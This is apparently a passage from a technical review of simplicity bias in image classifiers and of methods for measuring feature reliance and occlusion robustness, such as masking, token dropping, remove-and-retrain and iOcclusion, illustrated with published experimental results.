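The last layer tends to give more total weight to a feature that has more copies. Suppose the weights on features $a$ and $b$ must add up to 2, and that training favours the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. With one copy of each feature, both get a weight of 1. With five copies of $a$ and one of $b$, the sum of squares is smallest when each of the six copies gets a weight of 1/3. Feature $a$ then has a combined weight of 5/3 and $b$ only 1/3, although the two are equally predictive.

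Addepalli and colleagues also used the ten-class digit-and-photograph task, but with a separate network for each half and a shared last layer. They could then remove the label information from either half by replacing its network's output with the average output. Accuracy was 99.84% with both halves, 97.44% with the digits alone and 51.92% with the photographs alone. Retraining the last layer to use the photographs raised the photograph-only accuracy to about 65%, while a network trained from the start on only the photographs reached about 88.5%. The original model had learned a good deal about the photographs, but less than it could have, and its last layer made poor use of what it had learned.

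Marcu's ordinary network agreed with the photograph only 10.04% of the time, but this does not show that it ignored the photograph entirely. Marcu's test set paired a digit of one class with a photograph of another, so a network that made some use of the photograph but relied more on the digit would get much the same result. Averaging out the digit removes this conflict. The experiments also used different network designs, and Addepalli's gave the photographs their own path to the last layer. The unchanged logits for Shah and colleagues' two-class images are better evidence that the photographs had no influence.

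Addepalli and colleagues then added a penalty that is low only if the inputs to the last layer can be reconstructed from its outputs, which discourages the layer from discarding features. With this penalty, accuracy on the photographs without the digits rose from 51.92% to 68.12%, while ordinary test accuracy stayed at 99.84%.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, look for ignored features without naming them in advance. They test whether a network depends on only a few directions in its input space, where a direction is a weighted sum of the input coordinates. If it does, its output should stay nearly the same when an example keeps its values along those directions and takes everything else from another example. They call this simplicity bias only if a second network can also predict the label well from what the first one ignores.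 They prove that very wide networks with one hidden layer, if their training converges and certain technical conditions hold, rely on a single linearly separable coordinate, no matter how many harder coordinates could also predict the label. This result covers a much broader class of data than the theorem of Shah and colleagues.

They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, and kept it unchanged. They then trained a network with one hidden layer on its 2,048 outputs. Imagenette is a small subset of ImageNet, and Waterbirds shows land and water birds against backgrounds that usually match the bird.

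| Data | Directions | Ordinary accuracy | Everything else swapped | Only these directions swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.05% | 89.94% | 49.53% |
| Imagenette, all classes | 10 | 79.52% | 75.89% | 9.33% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.88% | 91.47% | 62.51% |

A few directions out of 2,048 therefore accounted for most of the accuracy, and new networks trained on the rest still did well. But swapping the rest changed the logits by a quarter to a third, so the networks did not ignore it in the strict sense that Shah and colleagues use.

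A network can also use many features through few directions. The majority vote of $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ depends only on their sum, which is one direction, but it uses three features. Each of the 2,048 outputs already combines information from across the photograph. The experiments show that the networks left useful information unused, but they can't show how many parts or attributes of a bird influenced the answer.

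The method might produce better ensembles, because the networks share fewer mistakes. Two networks trained independently on the two-class Imagenette task had about 96% of their mistakes in common. When Morwani and colleagues removed the first network's main directions before training the second, the overlap fell to about 79%.

### How much data it takes to change features

The explanations so far concern how training proceeds. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, instead ask when a complex feature is worth learning. Imagine sending someone the labels of $N$ training examples in as few bits as possible, when the receiver already has the inputs. You could first send a rule for predicting the labels and then send corrections. A simple rule is short but needs more corrections, and the cost of corrections grows with $N$. If a rule takes $L$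 bits to describe and wastes $D$ bits per label, its total cost is $L+ND$. The complex rule becomes cheaper when $N$ exceeds

$$N^*=\frac{L_{\text{complex}}-L_{\text{simple}}}{D_{\text{simple}}-D_{\text{complex}}}.$$

For example, if the simple rule takes 100 bits and uses 0.5 extra bits per label, while the complex rule takes 1,000 bits and uses 0.2 extra bits per label, the switch from the simple rule to the complex one happens at 3,000 examples.

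Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to classify coloured digits as smaller or greater than five. Colour was an easy clue and the digit's shape a harder one. Some versions added a third clue, small patterns at the edge of the image, which was very accurate but required the network to memorise many patterns. They varied the amount of training data and recorded the points at which the network's main feature changed. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across configurations. Networks needed less data to switch to shape when colour was less reliable, and more data to switch away from shape when there were more edge patterns.

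The prediction depends partly on measurements of networks. To estimate the length of a rule, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative and added up the extra error the networks made while learning it. The theory takes as given how quickly a network learns each feature alone, and predicts what happens when the features compete. It also assumes that each rule uses a separate set of features and that the learner switches abruptly between rules, whereas the real networks switched gradually and probably used a mixture of rules near the switching point.

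This account might also explain why networks relied only on the noisy linear feature. That feature leaves 10% of the labels to chance, which adds 0.1 bits per label, or 4,000 bits over the 40,000 training examples. If a rule for 7-slabs takes over 4,000 bits more to describe than the linear rule, a learner that minimises the total number of bits should keep the linear rule at that training-set size and drop it when given enough data. Shah and colleagues used only one training-set size in that experiment, so we can't tell from it whether more data would have made the networks switch.

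More data can make networks rely less on the features that people would prefer. When the edge patterns were available, reliance on the digit's shape peaked at an intermediate amount of data, then fell as the networks relied more on the patterns. During this decline, the networks became more accurate on data of the same kind.

### Do built data sets exaggerate the neglect?

These experiments may exaggerate how often and how completely networks ignore useful features, because real photographs rarely contain one trivial clue that is enough to determine the label. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) studied a ResNet-50 with 78.9% accuracy on ImageNet. They extracted 10,000 features from its second-to-last layer, each a direction in the layer's activity. The earlier in the network a linear readout could recover a feature,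 the simpler they considered it. They measured a feature's importance by its average contribution to the score for a class.

The simple features included the colours of sky and sea, lines and blurred backgrounds. The complex ones included ears, whiskers and insect legs. The network had learned many complex features, unlike a network that uses one feature and ignores 49, and this partly supports the objection. But the more complex features generally contributed less to its answers. This pattern was absent after the first pass through the training data and clear after the ninetieth, so training produced it. The most important 1% of features also became simpler during training, in the sense that earlier layers could supply them.

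Fel and colleagues studied only one network, and their method can find only features that the network has learned. If training had kept the network from learning a useful feature, as it did with the slabs, that feature would not be among the 10,000. They also did not control for how useful each feature was. In the constructed data sets, the simple feature was no more predictive than the complex ones, and sometimes less, so a preference for it must have come from training. In ImageNet, a patch of blue sky may be more important than whiskers partly because it helps to identify more of the classes.

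## How can a feature be removed without adding a new one?

We can test whether a network relies on a cat's whiskers by removing them and seeing if its answer changes. This was easy in the constructed data sets, where each feature was a separate number or half of an image, so Shah and colleagues could swap it for the same part of another example. Features in photographs are harder to separate. Most classifiers need a value for every pixel, so we have to replace the whiskers with something else, and the replacement can also affect the answer. A removal artefact is information that the removal adds to the input, such as the edge of a black patch.

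Vision transformers are a partial exception. They cut an image into small squares and turn each square into a list of numbers, called a token. They can run on an incomplete set of tokens, so a researcher can leave some out.

| Method | What fills the gap | What a fair test of reliance assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Black or grey patch | One fixed colour | The model treats the colour and outline of the patch as no evidence |
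| Blur | A smoothed copy of the region | The feature is in the fine detail |
| Patch from another image | Real pixels | The seams and new content don't favour any class |
| Permutation | The same feature from another example | The model behaves normally on odd combinations of features |
| Conditional sampling | Values that fit the rest of the input | The rest of the input doesn't give the feature away |
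| Dropping tokens | Nothing | The model can handle an incomplete image |
| Retraining | Usually a fixed colour, in training as well | The new model relies on the same features as the old one |

### Choosing a replacement

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, describe three common choices with one formula. Let $S$ be the features to remove and $S^c$ the ones to keep, and let $f$ now stand for the model's score for one class. The score without $S$ is an average over possible replacements:

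$$f_{-S}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}_S\sim q}\big[f(x_{S^c},\tilde{x}_S)\big].$$

The methods differ in the distribution $q$ that supplies the replacement $\tilde{x}_S$. With a fixed baseline, $q$ always gives the same value, such as black. With the marginal distribution, $q$ gives values that $S$ takes across the data, regardless of the example's other features, $x_{S^c}$. Permutation and randomised accuracy both use the marginal distribution, but randomised accuracy counts correct answers instead of averaging scores. With the conditional distribution, $q$ gives only values that are plausible alongside $x_{S^c}$.

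Conditional sampling produces the most realistic inputs, but it can leave in place the information that the test should remove. In the stacked images of Shah and colleagues, a zero always appeared with a car. Conditional sampling would therefore replace the zero with another zero, and the output would hardly change, even though the network relied entirely on the digit. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that if two models agree on all realistic inputs, conditional removal gives the same result for both. It therefore could not distinguish a network that uses only the digit from one that uses only the photograph.

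They consider this property reasonable, and for some purposes it is. They cite work in which researchers altered models so that tests using unrealistic inputs would miss the models' reliance on sensitive features, and other work in which conditional sampling revealed it. But finding out which of two redundant features a network uses requires changing one without the other, which produces inputs unlike any in the data.

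Such inputs can also distort the result. If we shuffle height among patients and leave weight alone, some toddlers will be as tall as adults, and the model's predictions for them may be close to arbitrary. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, studied this problem in random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. One simulation had six features in two correlated groups and two independent features. Permutation ranked the independent features as the least important, while conditional permutation ranked them as the most important. Foote and Krizanc treat the conditional ranking as correct. However, a conditional score is also lower for any feature that others can replace, so unrealistic inputs are not the only cause of the disagreement. Conditional permutation also becomes too slow on large data sets.

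Replacing part of an image raises further difficulties. Black is a popular replacement because an input of zero contributes nothing in a very simple model, but Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call the choice "quite arbitrary" for real networks. Blurring a region keeps its average colour, so it would barely affect the model that identifies swans by how pale the photograph is. A patch from another photograph has realistic content but leaves visible seams and may show an object from another class.

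A fixed colour can also fail to remove the feature. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that blacking out a cat along its exact outline leaves its silhouette in the picture. A second model can instead paint in realistic content, but *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) warns that these more complex methods can introduce artefacts too. If the model paints new ears onto the cat, it has not removed the feature.

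### Why covered images become "trucks"

In the story about cats and trucks, model B could still recognise a cat without seeing its ears. But hiding the ears behind a large rectangle adds straight horizontal and vertical edges, which B may associate with trucks. B then gets the answer wrong because of the added edges. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett argue that B is still robust to the loss of the ears, even though its accuracy falls when the rectangle covers them.

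This happens with real networks. In *On Pitfalls of Measuring Occlusion Robustness through Data Distortion*, Marcu (2022) covered parts of CIFAR-10 images with black rectangles and checked which wrong answers became more common. Normally trained networks tended to classify the covered images as trucks.

Marcu and Prügel-Bennett measure this tendency with a data interference index. They calculate it as follows:

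1. Train the same kind of network five times with different random starting points. Each of these is a run.
2. For each run $r$ and class $c$, count how often the network wrongly answers $c$ on the altered images, and subtract the same count for the original images.
3. Keep only the increases, express them as percentages and scale them by the number of classes. Call the result $u_c^r$.
4. Find the class $m$ with the largest average increase over all runs.
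5. Multiply the average share of the increase that goes to $m$ by the average size of the increase for $m$:

$$\mathrm{DI}=\mathbb{E}_r\!\left[\frac{u_m^r}{\sum_c u_c^r}\right]\times\mathbb{E}_r\big[u_m^r\big].$$

Suppose the scaled increases in every run are 3 for "truck" and 0.5 each for "ship" and "dog". "Truck" accounts for three quarters of the total, so the index is $0.75\times 3=2.25$. If the same total of 4 were spread evenly over eight classes, the index would be $0.125\times 0.5\approx 0.06$. The index is also low if the largest increase is for a different class in each run.

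Marcu estimated the index expected from chance alone by assigning the extra errors of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to random classes, which gave 0.10. Adding mild random noise to the images gave 0.09. The table shows the index for large patches on CIFAR-10. It includes networks trained with FMix and two other image-mixing methods, MixUp (which blends two whole images) and CutMix (which pastes a rectangle from one image into another).

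| Training | Black patches | Patches from CIFAR-100 images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.25 | 0.18 |
| MixUp | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| FMix | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| CutMix | 2.20 | 0.08 |

Black patches therefore put some networks at a much greater disadvantage than others, and changing the patch's content changes which networks those are. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett emphasise the disadvantage to ordinary and MixUp networks. However, the CutMix network has the highest index for black patches, though its five runs varied a lot. That network had seen many pasted rectangles in training, and real image patches hardly biased it. Straight edges alone are thus unlikely to explain its reaction to black patches, and the solid colour probably matters too.

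A high index might also arise because a network must output some class even when almost all of the image is covered, and it may have a default. This could explain part of the result with large black patches, but it is less plausible when most of the image is visible. When patches from other images covered just 30% of the pixels, the ordinary network's index was 1.67, probably because the patch itself pushed the network towards one class.

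The problem can affect classes other than trucks. When Marcu and Prügel-Bennett removed trucks from CIFAR-10 and retrained the networks on the other nine classes, the ordinary network tended to classify covered images as ships, with an index of 1.11, compared with 0.16 for the network trained with CutMix.

The index has no threshold above which a test becomes unfair, and Marcu warns against comparing its values across data sets. It can show that a removal method favours one class, but it can't measure how much accuracy the network would have kept without the artefact.

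### Missingness bias and dropped tokens

Jain and colleagues found the same problem on ImageNet and named it missingness bias. They divided photographs into squares of 16×16 pixels and blacked out more and more of the squares. As they did so, a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", that fit a picture full of black squares but have little to do with what remains of the photograph.

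The network often changed its answer even when the squares least important to it were masked first. With a quarter of the image masked, its new answers were mostly unrelated to its original ones, as measured by a database of word meanings. Much of the fall in accuracy came from the mask itself, so a researcher who saw only that fall might wrongly conclude that the network needed every part of the image.

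For comparison, they dropped the corresponding tokens from the input of a small vision transformer. Its original prediction changed much less often than the ResNet's, and when it changed, the new prediction was usually related to the old one. In one example, they removed parts of a photograph of a flatworm in three different ways. The ResNet predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling", while the transformer predicted "flatworm" twice and "sea slug" once.

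This comparison changes both the network and the removal method, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from dropping tokens. Some may come from the network. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which vision transformers handled the masking of large regions better than convolutional networks did.

In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) use token dropping to find which parts of an image a model relies on. Their transformer divides each image into 196 tokens. They drop one token at a time and record how much the model's confidence in the correct class falls. They then check whether the tokens with the largest effect lie on the object or in the background.

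They argue that this isolates the loss of information, because nothing replaces the missing token. That is an advantage over a black patch, but the method still assumes that the model can handle an incomplete set of tokens, which it never sees in ordinary training. Each remaining token also carries a code for its position, so the model could in principle detect the shape of the gap. In practice this seems to do little harm. When Jain and colleagues trained a transformer with half of its tokens missing, it responded to removal in much the same way as one with ordinary training.

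Token dropping can't remove colour or texture from a whole image, and it doesn't work on networks that need a complete grid of pixels. Dropping one token at a time can also miss redundant features, as it did with the majority voter.

### Removing features and retraining

Another way to deal with an unfamiliar patch is to train a new network on images that contain it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a procedure called remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to test methods that rank pixels by importance. The researcher replaces the chosen pixels with the average colour in every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. The new network can learn to disregard the replacement colour because it sees that colour throughout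 training.

Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50 that scored 76.68% on intact images fell to 0.5% on the altered ones, but new networks trained on altered images averaged 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, so the original network's drop in accuracy does not show that the removal destroyed that information.

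But the retrained network may rely on different features from the original. Shah and colleagues' original networks relied entirely on the linear feature, but the networks trained without it did just as well by using the slabs, so a researcher who looked only at the retrained networks would see no drop in performance.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the original, and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of a feature is gone. They recommend removing progressively more features and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy. This can reveal redundancy in the data, but it doesn't identify which copy the original network used. *GANMEX* (2020) also says that ROAR indicates the key features in a data set more than it measures a particular model.

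The synthetic data that Hooker and colleagues used to support retraining can also illustrate its limits. Only four of the 16 features contained information about the label, and they removed the other 12 first. Without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly, but with retraining it held up until they began to remove the informative features. They interpret the early fall as a failure of the test without retraining.

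However, all 16 features in their formula also contain noise from a shared source. A linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate this noise and subtract it from the other four. Such a model relies on features that do not predict the label, so its accuracy should fall without them. After retraining, a new model can cancel the noise by comparing the four informative features with one another. The test without retraining may therefore have given the correct result for the original model, while ROAR correctly showed where the data held information about the label.

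A retrained network's score is a lower estimate of $\mathrm{acc}^*$ from the four-feature example, the best accuracy attainable from the features that remain. At least 63.53% of the test photographs must be classifiable from a random tenth of their pixels, regardless of what the original network did with those pixels.

Jain and colleagues also trained a ResNet on images with half of the squares blacked out and then used that one network for all later tests. This greatly reduced missingness bias. The method works well for someone who is about to build a model and wants to be able to examine it, but it can't be used to find out what an existing network relies on.

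### Interplay occlusion

Marcu and Prügel-Bennett wanted to measure an existing network's robustness without retraining it and without letting the artefacts decide the result. Their measure, interplay occlusion or iOcclusion, compares accuracy on training images with accuracy on test images. Write $A$ for accuracy and $D^p$ for a set of images with $p\%$ of the pixels hidden. Then

$$\mathrm{iOcclusion}_p=\left|\frac{A(D^p_{\text{train}})-A(D^p_{\text{test}})}{A(D_{\text{train}})-A(D_{\text{test}})}\right|.$$

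The denominator is the ordinary gap between training and test accuracy, which exists because networks usually do better on the images they learned from. The numerator is the same gap on images partly covered by a patch. A higher score is supposed to mean greater robustness, because a robust network should still recognise its training images when part of each is hidden, which keeps the gap large. If the patch confuses the network, accuracy falls towards chance on both sets and the gap closes.

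For example, the gap for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell from 5.47 percentage points on intact images to 1.06 points with 30% of the pixels hidden, which gives a score of $1.06/5.47\approx 0.19$. For a network trained with FMix, the gap grew from 4.58 to 7.32 points, a score of about 1.60.

Marcu and Prügel-Bennett used Grad-CAM to choose which pixels to hide. This method estimates how strongly each region of an image affects a network's output. They hid the most important pixels in about half of the image batches and the least important in the rest.

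There were no known correct values to compare iOcclusion scores with, so the researchers checked whether the scores stayed the same when they should. They covered parts of CIFAR-10 images with either black pixels or pieces of CIFAR-100 images. Accuracy differed clearly between the two coverings, while the iOcclusion scores were similar. They also compared typical and unusual CIFAR-100 images. Ordinary accuracy differs between these groups, but their iOcclusion scores were within each other's margin of error.

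Another test used a network trained with only three fixed irregular masks, which made it more sensitive to rectangular edges than the FMix network. With 30% of the pixels hidden, its accuracy was 60.8%, close to the MixUp network's 58.7% and far below the FMix network's 78.0%. Its iOcclusion score was 1.20, closer to FMix's 1.46 than to MixUp's 0.57. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett count this as a success for iOcclusion because they expect training with masks to make a network robust. Their expectation is reasonable, but the test supports iOcclusion only if it is true.

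They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. These networks memorised the training set but could only guess on test images. With half of each image hidden, ordinary and FMix networks both scored about 10% on test images, but the iOcclusion score was 0.15 for ordinary networks and 0.48 for FMix networks. The scores differed because the FMix networks were better at recognising partly hidden training images. It is debatable whether this should count as robustness, since neither kind of network could classify new images.

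### What a ratio of gaps can hide

A network that lost no accuracy would have the same gap before and after, so it would score 1. The FMix network scored 1.60, but its accuracy on test images must have fallen for the gap to grow that much. A higher score is therefore not always better.

The score can also differ between networks that do equally well on new images. Suppose two networks each score 100% on intact training images, 95% on intact test images and 60% on covered test images. If one scores 62% on covered training images and the other 80%, their iOcclusion scores are $2/5=0.4$ and $20/5=4$. The second network might have memorised its training images well enough to recognise them from fragments. Marcu similarly suggests that a network can be too robust on its training data if it has learned accidental clues.

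Taking a ratio doesn't cancel out the artefact either. Suppose a patch's edges turn 40% of a network's correct answers into "truck", on training and test images alike. Accuracy falls from 100% to 60% on the training images and from 95% to 57% on the test images, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3 and the score is 0.6. The score would be the same if the edges had no effect but the patch hid something essential in 40% of the images the network had classified correctly. The tests with different patches suggest that the measure is less sensitive to artefacts than plain accuracy is, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

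Dividing by the train-test gap makes the score unreliable when the gap is small. If the gap on covered images is 1 point, a network with an ordinary gap of 0.2 points scores 5, and one with a gap of 0.1 scores 10. Even with 10,000 test images, that 0.1-point difference could be due to chance. If training and test accuracy are equal, the score is undefined. The CIFAR-10 networks had gaps of roughly 5 points, large enough to avoid these problems, but a model that sees each training example only once may have almost no gap.

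The measure also depends on the assumption that more robust networks have a larger gap on covered images. Marcu finds this intuitive but says it could not be verified. Checking it would require separating the effect of what a patch hides from the effect of what it adds, which is the problem iOcclusion was meant to solve.

Sometimes there is no need to separate the effect of removing a feature from the effect of adding one. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett suggest that in a factory or clinic where only a few known objects could block the view, it may be safer to test with those objects. Any misleading edges the objects add will also be present in use, so the test should count the errors they cause.

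## Do more accurate models cope better when important inputs are removed?

More accurate models sometimes cope better when part of the input is missing. But differences in robustness to missing input are often many times larger than differences in test accuracy, and models with the same test accuracy can differ greatly in robustness. Most of the evidence comes from covering parts of test images, so the results also depend on how much the cover itself misleads each model.

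### One network design, four training methods

Marcu and Prügel-Bennett trained one network design on CIFAR-10 in four ways: without mixing images, with MixUp, with CutMix, and with FMix. They then covered 30% of each test image with a piece of a CIFAR-100 image. Marcu reports accuracy on intact images for three of the four methods. *Understanding and Enhancing Mixed Sample Data Augmentation* (Harris, Marcu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced FMix, reports it for all four, but for separately trained networks of the same design. The last column of the table comes from a version of the test in which Marcu used black patches instead.

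| Training | Intact images, thesis | Intact images, FMix paper | 30% covered, image patches | 30% covered, black patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 94.6% | 48.0% | 40.6% |
| MixUp | 95.2% | 95.7% | 58.7% | 52.6% |
| CutMix | – | 96.0% | 76.6% | 82.4% |
| FMix | 95.5% | 96.1% | 78.0% | 82.7% |

The methods rank in the same order in every column, so the more accurate networks cope better in this comparison. But accuracy with FMix is only 1.0 to 1.5 points higher than with ordinary training on intact images, compared with 30 points higher on images covered with image patches and 42 points higher on images covered with black patches. Accuracies near 100% have little room to differ, so comparing errors may be fairer. By the thesis's figures, the FMix network made 18% fewer errors than the ordinary one on intact images and 58% fewer on images covered with image patches.

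The training methods explain the order at least as well as accuracy does. CutMix and FMix both paste part of one image into another, so their training images closely resemble the test images. MixUp never hides a region completely, and its network falls in between. With only four methods, we can't separate the effect of higher accuracy from the effect of training on similar images.

Comparing networks with the same training partly avoids this problem. Marcu trained five CutMix networks that differed only by chance, and their accuracy under image patches had a spread of 8.55 points. (The thesis gives their average as 72.6% rather than 76.6%, which may be a misprint.) Harris and colleagues' CutMix networks had a spread of only 0.07 points on intact images. These were different networks, and the spread with black patches was smaller, at 1.6 points. Still, if one CutMix network scores a tenth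 of a point higher than another on the ordinary test, we learn almost nothing about which will do better with part of the image covered.

The order of the methods on intact images also depends on the network. On WideResNet, Harris and colleagues found that MixUp was the most accurate at 96.60%, followed by CutMix at 96.53% and FMix at 96.38%. On the largest network they tried, MixUp scored 97.92%, below the 98.31% achieved without mixing. If robustness followed accuracy, MixUp should give the most robust WideResNet, which would be surprising given its results above. The figures for covered images come only from the smaller network, so we can't tell whether this is the case.

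The differences in robustness between the four methods depend on which parts of the image the researcher hides and how large the hidden pieces are. In Marcu's iOcclusion test, the ordinary network was about as robust as the CutMix and FMix networks to losing unimportant pixels, but far less robust than all the others to losing important ones. With a small fraction of the image hidden in squares from an 8×8 grid, the ordinary and MixUp networks did almost as well as the other two, but they fell further behind with the larger squares of a 4×4 grid. Marcu suggests that many small gaps act more like noise than like an object blocking the view.

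### Transformers and older convolutional networks

Differences between network designs can be larger still. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) compared several families of vision transformer with convolutional networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They divided each image into 196 squares and blacked out some of them. They called this PatchDrop, but the blacked-out squares stayed in the input, unlike the tokens that Jain and colleagues dropped.

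With half of the squares blacked out at random, a ResNet-50 scored 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size, scored 70%. DeiT-B, a larger transformer from the same family, scored 37% with 90% of the image removed.

Test accuracy can't account for the 70-point gap between the transformer and the ResNet-50 under the black squares. ResNet-50s usually score between 76% and 79% on intact ImageNet photographs, so even a perfect transformer would be at most about 24 points ahead.

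Naseer and colleagues also chose squares by their content. They used a separate transformer, DINO, to find the main object in each photograph, then blacked out the squares with either the most or the least information about it. The transformers did much better than the ResNet-50 in both cases. Marcu's test hid the pixels that mattered most to the network under test, whereas DINO picks the same squares for every network, whether or not the network relies on them. A network that recognises ships by the sea around them would do well with the ship blacked out but badly in Marcu's test, which would hide the sea.

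The researchers compared each network's final features for an intact image with those for the same image with squares blacked out. With half of the image missing, the correlation was 0.77 for DeiT-B and 0.13 for the ResNet-50. They attribute the transformers' advantage to self-attention, which lets a network weight each part of an image according to the image's content. In the later layers of DeiT-B, attention was mostly on the visible squares.

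However, Jain and colleagues found that black squares themselves mislead a ResNet-50, so a score of 0.1% doesn't mean that the network needed the missing half of the picture. The score does show that the network fails badly when black squares cover its input, but it is weaker evidence about how many features the network normally uses.

Training is another possible explanation. Naseer and colleagues note that developers typically train vision transformers with heavy augmentation, which means altering the training images in many ways. Newer convolutional networks, which borrow some of the transformers' design and training, do much better than ResNet-50. *A deeper look into occlusion types and their impact* describes a test on 80 objects, each about a quarter covered by horizontal lines. Transformers were far more robust than standard convolutional networks such as ResNet, but ConvNeXt, a newer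 convolutional network, did about as well as the transformers. So the large gap that Naseer and colleagues found does not apply to convolutional networks in general.

### Equal accuracy, different weaknesses

*Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (Lee, Bargal and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to holding accuracy fixed. It compares ConvNeXt with Swin, a vision transformer, at two sizes, "tiny" (T) and "small" (S). At each size, the two networks have the same number of parameters, need the same amount of computation and have similar accuracy on ImageNet.

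Lee and colleagues trained a second version of each network with Patch Mixing, which divides a training image into a grid, replaces randomly chosen squares with squares from another training image, and mixes the two labels in proportion. The original training already included MixUp, CutMix and random erasing, which covers part of some training images. They had to turn off random erasing when they added Patch Mixing because the two together removed too much information and lowered accuracy.

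They tested the networks on three sets of partly hidden objects:

- SMD consists of ImageNet photographs with cut-out pictures of things like popcorn and skateboards pasted over roughly 10%, 20% or 30% of the image.
- NVD consists of simulated scenes in which one object passes in front of another.
- ROD consists of real photographs of household objects behind painted wooden blocks or pieces of cardboard.

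For NVD and ROD, an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the network's top five.

| Network | Intact ImageNet | SMD | NVD | ROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 40.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T, Patch Mixing | 82.1% | 48.9% | 26.1% | 42.6% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 83.1% | 49.4% | 21.9% | 48.4% |
| ConvNeXt-S, Patch Mixing | 83.2% | 50.1% | 25.8% | 48.4% |
| Swin-T | 81.2% | 56.5% | 18.4% | 41.9% |
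| Swin-T, Patch Mixing | 81.3% | 57.2% | 18.9% | 40.2% |
| Swin-S | 83.2% | 60.4% | 20.5% | 44.3% |
| Swin-S, Patch Mixing | 82.9% | 60.2% | 18.2% | 48.2% |

ConvNeXt-S with Patch Mixing and the original Swin-S both score 83.2% on intact images. Swin-S is 10.3 points better on SMD, but ConvNeXt-S is 5.3 points better on NVD and 4.1 points better on ROD. Their equal test accuracy doesn't predict these differences, and it isn't clear which model we should call more robust.

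The table below gives the correlation between accuracy on intact ImageNet images and accuracy on each test, calculated from the scores above. Eight networks are too few for a firm estimate. A value of 1 means the two accuracies rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Networks | SMD | NVD | ROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ConvNeXts | 0.84 | −0.51 | 0.97 |
| Four Swins | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
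| All eight | −0.04 | 0.27 | 0.82 |

Within each design, the more accurate networks did better on SMD and ROD. When we combine the two designs, this relationship remains on ROD but disappears on SMD, because every Swin beat every ConvNeXt on SMD regardless of their accuracy on intact images. On NVD, higher accuracy went with better results in one design and worse results in the other.

Most of the variation within each design comes from size. The small networks are one to two points more accurate than the tiny ones, and they usually cope better with hidden objects. Among networks of the same design and size, accuracy on intact images has little relationship to accuracy on hidden objects. Patch Mixing changed the former by at most 0.3 points but the latter by up to 3.9. In Swin-S, it lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on intact images and 2.3 on NVD, and raised it by 3.9 on ROD. Some of these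 differences may be noise from a single training run, and the NVD and ROD scores also depend on how well a network recognises those objects when nothing is in the way.

Lee and colleagues conclude that transformers handle hidden objects better than convolutional networks, and call the difference "incontrovertible". Their evidence is strong when they replace squares of an image with squares from another image, because ConvNeXt's accuracy falls much faster than Swin's. Swin also does better on SMD, but both Swin-T and Swin-S do worse than their ConvNeXt counterparts on NVD. Training with Patch Mixing closed the gap on images with replaced squares, but on SMD the ConvNeXt-T trained this way was still 7.6 points behind the original Swin-T. Training on one kind of occlusion seems to help only a little with another.

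### Noise on the object or on the background

Networks with similar accuracy can also depend on different parts of the picture. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) collected about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with an outline of the object in each. They took many pretrained networks and trained only a new last layer for the ten classes. All the networks scored above 90% on intact test images.

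They then added random noise either to the object (the foreground) or to everything else (the background). Write $a_{fg}$ for accuracy with noise on the object, $a_{bg}$ for accuracy with noise on the background, and $\bar a$ for the average of the two. Their measure of relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\mathrm{RFS}=\frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}.$$

A positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does. The denominator is the largest possible gap between the two accuracies given their average, which keeps a generally fragile network from looking more focused on the object than a robust one. For example, if a network scores 60% with noise on the object and 80% with noise on the background, the average is 70%. The largest possible gap with that average is 60 points (100% and 40%), so the RFS is $0.2/0.6\approx 0.33$.

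The networks differed widely in average accuracy under noise and in RFS. Larger networks were more robust on average, especially among transformers. ResNets with adversarial training had the lowest RFS of any group, so they depended more on the background, relative to the object, than ordinary ResNets did. This surprised Moayeri and colleagues, since earlier work had linked reliance on the background to vulnerability to adversarial attacks. Networks trained to match different versions of an image, or images with their captions, also tended to have a low RFS.

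DeiTs had a much lower RFS than other vision transformers trained on more data with less augmentation. Moayeri and colleagues think that heavy augmentation may have made DeiTs more sensitive to backgrounds. If so, that might partly explain why DeiTs do so well when black squares hide the object, since they could use more information from the rest of the picture. But neither experiment was designed to test this, and the two studies damaged the images in different ways.

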